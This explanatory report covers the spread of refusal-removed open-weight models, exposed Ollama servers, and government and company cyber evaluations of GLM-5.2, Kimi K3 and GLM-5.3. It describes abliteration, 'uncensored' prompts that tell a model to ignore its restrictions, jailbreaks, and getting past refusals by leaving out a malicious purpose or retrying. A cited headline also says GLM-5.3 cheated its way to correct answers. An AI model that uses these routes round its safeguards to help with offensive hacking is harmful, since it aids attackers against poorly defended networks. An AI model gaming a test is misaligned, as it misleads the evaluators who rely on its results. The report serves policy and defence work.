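*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an 11 November article on the news site Transformer, reports that the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as altered in July. Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many other altered models online. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* mentions that an altered copy of GLM-5.3 was removed for breaking the content policy, which may be the same case.

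Hugging Face's policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to a May 2026 copy in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. A model advertised for cyberattacks clearly falls under the ban. A general-purpose Llama without refusals is a harder case, because it can write malware on request but its maker may have intended it for fiction or research. Lin and colleagues read the policy more strictly and treat uploading any uncensored model as a violation. Stokel-Walker sees the thousands of remaining models as a test of whether Hugging Face follows its own policy.

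According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must also take appropriate steps before publishing to minimise the risk that their content could be used to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. This requirement does not mention malicious code. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, but Lin and colleagues write that it acts on uncensored models only after a user reports them. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a model opens a public discussion.

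Hugging Face could easily find many of these models because their makers label them. But removing every model with such a label would also remove copies that researchers use, and makers who wanted to stay on the site could stop using the labels.

### Models on exposed servers

Developers cannot see how people use a downloaded model, but outsiders can observe some of the machines that run them. Over 293 days, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys looked for machines open to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, describes 175,108 machines in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own computer. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

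Llama models were the most common, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma 2. Many of the machines were online only briefly, and the researchers saw 36 per cent of them just once. A smaller group stayed online and accounted for most of the observations.

The researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, in about a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5 per cent of these visible prompts could enable harmful activity, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. Those prompts came from just under 2 per cent of all the models they observed, but the hidden prompts may differ. The category also covered fraud, hate speech and other harms, so the figure does not measure how many prompts concerned offensive code.

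Reuters also reported hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the guardrails. SentinelLABS counted at least 201 machines with standard "uncensored" prompts. These prompts tell a model to ignore its restrictions but do not change its weights, so they are closer to jailbreaks than to refusal removal. The count could miss a machine running an abliterated model with an ordinary prompt.

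An attacker can also misuse an exposed machine without the owner's involvement, by sending it requests while the owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half of the machines advertised tool use, which can include running code.

### What each link in the chain can check

Several parties often handle an altered model between the original developer and the user. The developer is best placed to intervene, because it can test a version without refusals and withhold the weights if that version is too dangerous. Google told the Financial Times that abliteration was a known problem for all open models and that it evaluated its own models before launch. A person close to Meta said the company does not release versions it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

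After release, the developer can still rely on its licence. Google's terms for Gemma forbid attempts to get around safety filters, so *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) did not release its altered copies of Gemma 2. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence, by contrast, allows people to redistribute altered copies. Some people also ignore licences. Lin and colleagues studied web applications built on uncensored open models and found that at least 25.5 per cent of those models were used in breach of their licences.

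People who alter a model can choose not to publish it, or can screen those who ask for it. The researchers who withheld their altered version of Gemma made people request access to five other models, but approved the requests automatically. It would be hard to persuade all modifiers to hold back because there are so many. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 on Hugging Face, and 61 per cent of them had published only one altered model.

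The people who compress and republish altered models are mostly not the people who alter them. Compression is also concentrated in far fewer accounts, three of which made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. 10a Labs therefore argues that action against a few of these accounts would affect availability more than action against individual modifiers. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 compressed models, but 10a Labs reports that other people's copies of them still circulate. Closing such an account may therefore slow the release of new copies more than it removes existing ones.

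A hosting site can examine model files and descriptions, restrict access, remove models and ban accounts, but other sites may carry the same models. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

Code-sharing sites face a similar decision about the tools that remove refusals. GitHub bans content that directly supports active attacks or malware campaigns, but exempts material that had a dual-use purpose before the abuse. It told the Financial Times that it allows source code that could help people develop malware because the code has educational value and benefits security work.

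An inference provider runs models on its own computers and sells access to them, so it can filter requests and vet customers much as the developer of a closed model can. Some providers instead sell access to models that do not refuse requests. SC Media reported on a start-up that offers altered open-weight models, including a version of GLM-5.3, to customers who want to carry out offensive cyber operations or test their defences. Customers can add a moderation layer, but the company has not yet introduced robust identity checks. Its co-founder said that defenders need to imitate attackers in order to move as fast as possible.

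Providers can also add to the supply. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an altered version of a Mistral model for its own service. Other people then published 73 repackaged versions on Hugging Face, and anyone could run them without going through the company.

Users who run an altered model on their own computers avoid the provider's checks, although a public hosting site may have a record of the download.

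### Who uses altered models, and what downloads leave out

There are good reasons to want a model without refusals. Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, told NPR in the report WXXI News carried that such models can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, said police might use one to simulate possible attacks. Researchers also need altered models to study how refusals work and how well they resist removal. The tool's author argues more broadly that a handful of companies should not decide what everyone else may ask.

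Criminals also appear to be interested. On one cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's guardrails, and another recommended the tool. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking.

10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub built to use these models. Its language model classified 25 per cent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Cybersecurity tools made up 16 per cent of the total, and only nine projects were dedicated malware generators. These labels describe the software's apparent purpose, not whether anyone used it in a crime.

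Download counts are an even weaker guide to intent, because the same file may go to a penetration tester, a novelist or a thief. The most downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' study, with more than 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that never had safeguards. Many of the people who downloaded it were probably not looking for an uncensored model.

The counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. One person may download several versions and run none of them, while thousands of people may use a single copy on a server. Growth in the number of altered models does not necessarily mean growing use either. 10a Labs found that the number of new GitHub projects using altered models began to rise in mid-2025, months before the surge in altered models. The rise coincided with improvements to Ollama that made models easier to install.

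Download counts also don't measure the skill of the user or the model. Removing refusals makes a model more willing to comply, but in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests it left cyber knowledge almost unchanged. Someone who cannot recognise a faulty exploit may get little from a small altered Llama, while an experienced attacker could get much more. Investigators can tell whether a download led to harm only by tracing an actual attack to the model behind it.

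## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: government tests with no power over release

How much someone can do with an altered model depends largely on how capable the original was. By mid-2026 the open-weight models best at hacking came from China, and the British and American governments were testing them. In June the Beijing company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, and several outside groups tested it afterwards. In July Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 as an online service, and government testers published their findings four days before the weights were due. The testers had no power to stop or delay either release.

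### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the American government. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own servers. The results therefore describe the model that anyone could download, not Z.ai's online service, which might have behaved differently. To check their set-up, the staff reproduced scores that Z.ai had published for a science test and a mathematics test, but Z.ai had published no cyber scores.

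One of CAISI's two main cyber tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones. The early ones include reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The score is the percentage of milestones reached, so a model can score fairly well without taking control of a target.

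The other test used difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag challenges |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI also wanted to compare models that had not all taken the same tests. It used item response theory, a method originally developed for human exams, which estimates a skill level for each model and a difficulty for each task from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, the relationship is

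odds of solving a task = 10^((skill − difficulty) ÷ 400)

A model whose skill equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. A model rated 400 points above the task's difficulty has about a 91 per cent chance, or odds of 10 to 1 in its favour. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed models.

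CAISI (2026) finished the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. By then the weights had been public for a month.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how CAISI worded the request. CAISI sent it 30 requests for help with activities such as sabotage and evading security software, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best. The model still refused most requests, and its replies tended to become less detailed.

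By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, even though each could run to 300 turns. The tasks require working exploits but include no stated malicious purpose.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, also found few limits on GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

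Saebo and colleagues found much the same in other open-weight models from 2026. Someone who wants GLM-5.2 to write an exploit may therefore only need to avoid saying why they want it. CAISI did not test any copy with its refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### How UK AISI estimated the lag

CAISI's comparison with Opus 4.6 implies that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, made this kind of estimate its main subject. The calculation is simple:

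lag = release date of the open model − release date of the closed model it matches

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

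The second was a group of cyber ranges. UK AISI describes one of them in detail, The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to carry it out. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan the rest of the attack itself. UK AISI generally ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

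| Open-weight model | Lag on the short tasks | Lag on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months (level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex) | Just under 7 months (level with Opus 4.5) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months (level with Opus 4.5) | More than 7 months (below Sonnet 4.5) |

UK AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months thus combines GLM-5.2's results on two kinds of test and is not a margin of error. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the cyber range, where it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best closed models at hacking even at release.

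UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The results on short tasks support its conclusion that the gap has narrowed. The cyber range result supports it less clearly, because a lag of just under seven months falls within the earlier span. UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. The earlier figures come from internal tests, so outsiders cannot easily check the trend.

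Token limits could also affect the estimate. In other research, UK AISI found that letting models use more computing power changes both their measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to advance. To check for this, it ran all 96 tasks in its full set with 50 million tokens each, and the open models still matched the same closed ones. UK AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not try to adapt its set-up to them. It also did not retrain them to hack better, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

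Refusals hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a short task, usually one involving reverse engineering, but a few retries got past the refusal.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. UK AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. Still, an attacker with a fixed budget could make more attempts with a cheaper model, so comparing models at an equal number of tokens probably understates what the attacker could get from it.

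UK AISI presents the lag as a few months in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar capability becomes available without the same safeguards. How long defenders will have in future is uncertain. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability UK AISI had seen, and it warns that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat them. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open model would match those two between August and November. In mid-August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) was already comparing Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with American ones.

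### Kimi K3: tested before the weights came out

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was one of the largest open-weight models ever announced, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At first, people could use it only through a hosted service. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Until then, it could still add filters, retrain the model or decide against releasing the weights.

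UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They compared it with GLM-5.2 and with the most cyber-capable American models, which they did not name. The table gives their results, with the American average on ExploitBench taken from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

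| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The American average is well above the 57.2 per cent that Mythos Preview scored in CAISI's earlier assessment, so the unnamed models were probably newer. GLM-5.2's score was also slightly higher than the 21.4 per cent CAISI had reported, which suggests that the testers ran ExploitBench somewhat differently. Scores from the two assessments are therefore not exactly comparable.

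On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 made more progress than GLM-5.2 but never gained full control of its target. The leading American models gained full control in about half the tasks. This result supports the institutes' main conclusion that Kimi K3 was significantly less capable than the best closed models. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating was less certain than the other models' because it came from ExploitBench alone.

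Kimi K3's result on the cyber range was more worrying. It completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done this, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

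Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the rate were 10 per cent and the attempts independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. The later steps of the attack involve longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so the average of 17 steps should not be read as just over half an attack.

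A real network would be harder in other ways. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts. The designers also built in a route to the end, which a real network may not have.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. The testers saw this in the hosted version, while Moonshot still controlled access. Publishing the weights would end that control, but the hosted model already showed little sign of refusing tasks like these, so an attacker might have few refusals to remove.

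### What was known before the release

UK AISI and CAISI updated their assessment on 12 August, after the weights had come out, and did not list the changes. However, the main capability results were already in the first version. UK AISI and CAISI had included a chart of ExploitBench results on the first day. On 24 July Shen reported the scores of Kimi K3 and the American models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covered both ExploitBench and The Last Ones, including the conclusion about weakly defended networks.

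The finding about safeguards was also public by the end of July. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026) reported both the finding and the release of the weights. The update may have corrected or clarified details, but Moonshot could have learned what the testers had found without waiting for it.

### Why the testers switched off the closed models' filters

The institutes measured the American models' capabilities with system-level safeguards disabled, but the public versions have these safeguards switched on.

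With the filters off, the testers could compare how well the models hacked. Leaving them on could have hidden some of the models' skill, much as Opus 4.7's refusals kept SaferAI from finishing its test. However, in its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI left in place the refusals trained into every model, which may have lowered some scores.

A fair comparison of skill does not measure what an attacker can get from each model. Suppose a closed model can solve 60 out of 100 exploit tasks, but its provider's filters block all but ten of those solutions. An open-weight model solves 30 and has no filters. An ordinary user would get three times as many exploits from the open-weight model, even though it can solve only half as many tasks.

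CAISI addressed part of this question for GLM-5.2 in separate safeguard tests. The American models had the same filters as their public versions, while GLM-5.2 had no added filters, as when someone runs it on their own computer. UK AISI and CAISI did not publish such a comparison for Kimi K3, so their finding that it was well behind the American models does not mean it would be less useful to an attacker.

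Filters do not make closed models safe from misuse either. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can still patch those models.

### What the assessment changed

Kimi K3 is the closest thing here to a natural experiment on whether publishing test results is enough to change a release. A few days before the developer released the weights, two governments reported that the model could complete a simulated attack and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. There is no sign that the developer delayed the release or altered the model because of the assessment.

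It is an imperfect experiment because nobody can observe what Moonshot would have done without the assessment, and four days is very little time to retrain such a large model. The company could also have used the findings to justify release, since Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI did not recommend for or against publishing the weights.

The licence added little protection against someone retraining Kimi K3 to attack computers. TechInformed reports that it allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model. Its conditions protect Moonshot's commercial interests. Some businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with the company, and products above certain revenue or user thresholds must carry Moonshot's branding.

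The tests gave companies with small, poorly protected networks evidence that a model anyone could soon download might be able to attack them without much human help. Those companies could respond by installing overdue patches or restricting access to important systems. GLM-5.2 had already helped defenders more directly, when Hugging Face used it to investigate a breach.

Once the weights were released, other testers could run Kimi K3 themselves. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model the company had seen solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none, and at the end of 2025 no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had solved any. Kimi K3 produced no confirmed result in Irregular's hardest test, a search for vulnerabilities in real software,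 and the best closed models were still clearly ahead. UK AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 for its estimate of the lag once the weights were available, but the posts on its website up to late October include no such result.

For its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot did filter the training data. It said in October that it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow over AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The July assessment may have contributed to this decision, but Moonshot also faced other pressures. A week earlier, China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware.

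Moonshot's stated aim would not have prevented the release of Kimi K3, because the best closed models were already much better at hacking. If the "absolute frontier" includes closed models, a developer can meet that aim and still publish a model that gives attackers more help than a filtered service would.

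## GLM-5.3: a two-week delay for safety testing

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, as an online service but held back the weights for about two weeks of further safety testing. The company had found the model better at exploiting software flaws than it expected. Its approach was more cautious than that of Moonshot, which planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within days of a warning from two governments about the model's capabilities. Several outside groups tested GLM-5.3's weights after their release.

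### How Z.ai staged the release

Paying customers could use GLM-5.3 from the first day. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article from launch day, lists the order of access as Z.ai's coding subscription, then its API, then the weights on Hugging Face. Z.ai limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

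For those two weeks, GLM-5.3 was effectively a closed model. Z.ai admitted, Axios reported, that it could not control how people modified or used the weights once it published them. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict access to their most cyber-capable models, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes their restrictions as permanent and Z.ai's as temporary.

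On 17 August Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, linked to Z.ai's launch page and warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, so he was not neutral. Blanco (2026) writes in *GLM-5.3* that the weights had been public for more than a month by 6 October, so the testing can't have delayed their release much beyond the planned two weeks.

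The delay does not seem to have covered GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters to the full model's 753 billion. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had already published Flash's weights when the full model's were still due. Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working exploit for the Chrome browser. This took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Holding back the strongest model in a family achieves less if a smaller one with some of the same skills is already available.

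Z.ai had not announced a licence for the full model at launch. It published GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, as it had GLM-5.2. This licence lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the work, and requires only that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. It doesn't forbid misuse or require anyone to keep the safeguards, so publishing a version of Flash without refusals doesn't breach it.

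### What Z.ai disclosed about its testing

At launch, Z.ai said its testing partners included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six Chinese security teams, among them Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai also reported that the partners had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, counted after experts reviewed the results and removed duplicates, according to MyBigPlunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

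News reports differ on how serious these flaws were. Axios described more than 1,000 of them as critical or high. ChinaTechNews and MyBigPlunge called them "medium-to-high", and MyBigPlunge gave an exact figure of 1,097. A total that includes medium-severity flaws could contain far fewer dangerous ones. "Medium-to-high" seems the safer reading, since two reports agree on it.

Outsiders could check little of this at launch because Z.ai had publicly disclosed only 53 of the flaws, about 2 per cent. It kept the rest secret while it notified the affected projects, which protects users because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. Axios also credits the discoveries to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so the total does not measure GLM-5.3 alone.

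In this work, which ChinaTechNews calls red-teaming, the testers used the model to look for weaknesses in other software, not in the model itself. The number of vulnerabilities found shows that GLM-5.3 and its relatives are useful to defenders, and by implication to attackers, but not whether the safeguards work. Z.ai announced these results on the day it launched the model, so they cannot have come from the two weeks of testing that followed.

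Z.ai has disclosed much less about those two weeks. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives detailed results for coding, office work and cybersecurity, but no refusal rates, no description of safeguards and no account of what the evaluation found or changed. It also doesn't report any test of a retrained or abliterated copy. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss did report a comparable test, which used malicious fine-tuning. Some early users complained that GLM-5.3 refused more than GLM-5.2 had, so Z.ai may have strengthened its safety training at some point. But outsiders never had the weights of the version launched on 14 August, so they cannot measure what the extra two weeks changed.

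Z.ai also chose its own testers. At least one of them was connected to the company, since Tsinghua researchers founded Z.ai in 2019, as CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

### Where the new cyber skill came from

Z.ai states in the model card that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Post-training is the training a developer does after the main stage of training on text, including safety training and practice on particular kinds of task.

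*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai trained the model using reinforcement learning on tasks in simulated workspaces called environments. It scaled up the method it had used for GLM-5.2 and applied it to a larger and more varied set of environments. Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so AI agents built some.

A separate AI grader scored the attempts. Z.ai accepted a grader's verdicts only if the grader passed a correct solution and failed an untouched or unfinished one. Z.ai also trained the model on each attempt as it came in, rather than waiting for a whole batch, and split the records of long attempts into shorter segments. This let the model learn from tasks with many steps, which require the kind of persistence gpt-oss lacked in OpenAI's tests.

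Z.ai's description of the resulting cyber capability as "emergent" is only partly right, because the company had also set out to improve it. According to Axios, Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai writes that the capability developed faster than expected, and the surprise was apparently how much the model's skill at finding flaws carried over to exploiting them. Z.ai's own figures are consistent with this.

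| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, building exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869, "two hours" | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, "six hours" | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

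GLM-5.3 had the highest score on CyberGym, where a model has to find a flaw in source code and confirm it by triggering an error. Its lead over Fable 5 was only 0.7 percentage points in a single run of 1,507 tasks, so it could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3 improved much more over GLM-5.2 on the two tests that involve exploitation, but it was still far behind the two closed models on them.

On ExploitBench, Z.ai credited GLM-5.3 with every milestone it reached in any of three rounds, which gives a higher score than a typical single attempt. The card describes this set-up only for GLM-5.3, so the other models' scores may come from different set-ups. However, Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match, to the nearest percentage point, the figures the British and American institutes published in July.

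ExploitGym's time limits are not clock times either. Z.ai adjusted them for how fast each model generates text, using 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. noze's *GLM-5.3* interprets this as giving the models equal numbers of tokens. Z.ai's note can also mean that each model got as many tokens as it could produce in that time at its own speed. On that reading, leaving aside other overheads:

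GLM-5.3 in two hours: 115 × 7,200 seconds = 828,000 tokens

Kimi K3 in six hours: 40 × 21,600 seconds = 864,000 tokens

It would then be fairer to compare GLM-5.3's 105 tasks in two hours with Kimi K3's 70 in six. GLM-5.3 is still ahead, but by much less than its 105 to 36 lead when both models had two hours.

### Why testing GLM-5.2 did not set a ceiling

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 four weeks before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, and rated the older model's cyber skills roughly level with those of Claude Opus 4.6. That may well have been accurate for the weights people could download. But further training of the same base model then more than doubled the ExploitBench score, and anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 already had the result of the most expensive stage of training.

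A test of released weights therefore shows only the minimum that others can get the model to do. Removing refusals before the test would have raised that minimum very little, because GLM-5.2 had refused almost no exploit tasks. Malicious fine-tuning can raise it further, but only as far as the testers' data, methods and budget allow.

In its test of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained the model on 264 security puzzles and saw almost no improvement, whereas Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on a broad range of coding, agentic and security tasks and saw a large improvement. The two models differ too much in size and earlier training to conclude that gpt-oss could have improved as much. Still, a small gain from one training run is weak evidence that a model has reached its limit.

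Few people could repeat what Z.ai did. The company has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, and an outsider would need to build suitable environments, find the computing power and get large-scale reinforcement learning to work. A lone criminal probably couldn't do this, but another AI company could, and perhaps so could a government or a group like the well-funded attacker OpenAI had in mind.

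Such a group could do this in private, without a new release to alert testers. The danger from existing weights can therefore grow after the official assessment ends. In this case, nobody needs to repeat the work because Z.ai published the result.

### How the published weights did in outside tests

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic had announced in April.

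Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the answer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that the company develops closed models, was considering a stock market listing and was calling for regulation at the time. Anthropic's capability figures are still believable, partly because Z.ai had made similar claims itself. Z.ai's score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although the set-ups differed.

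| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed models | Other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits (Anthropic) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | No comparable figure |
| Binary Exploitation, full control of a program (Anthropic) | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6%; Opus 4.6: 0% | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, scenarios completed at least once (Irregular) | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 and 12 of 12, in separate tests | GLM-5.2: none, in an earlier test |

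On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 12.2 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7 per cent. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. The comparison with earlier open models is more striking, because neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 had produced a complete exploit in the government tests in July.

The Binary Exploitation results are less informative. The test is internal to Anthropic, so outsiders can't easily repeat it, and Anthropic used 100 randomly selected tasks. GLM-5.3's score of 4 per cent therefore means four successes, too few to rank it against Mythos Preview, which had six. Even the difference between four successes and none could be partly luck.

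Anthropic also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for previously unreported flaws. In one session the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Kumari reports that the researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and network device software. Human experts took part in these sessions, so the results are better evidence of what a skilled person can do with the model than of what it can do alone.

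Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 about four months after Mythos Preview. If the two models are as close in exploit development as ExploitBench suggests, the lag was at the short end of UK AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months. By restricting access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic had given defenders a head start of about four months. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

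The lag looks longer in attacks with many linked stages. Irregular, the security company that had tested Kimi K3, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 scenarios based partly on real incidents. The model had to choose a line of attack, coordinate steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved between machines on a simulated network and wrote and repaired its own tools to extract the target data.

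Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 scenarios in one test and 12 of 12 in another. The number of scenarios varied, so the results aren't exactly comparable, but that can't explain a gap between 23 per cent and at least 90 per cent. GLM-5.3 seems to have come much closer to the best closed models at writing exploits than at running a whole operation.

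### Refusals before and after someone removes them

GLM-5.3 did not refuse any task in Irregular's 13 scenarios. But in Anthropic's tests, the unmodified model refused more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, and Tom's Hardware describes its refusal rate as on a par with that of Anthropic's own models. These results can both be true, because GLM-5.3's refusals may well depend on whether a request states a malicious purpose, as GLM-5.2's did.

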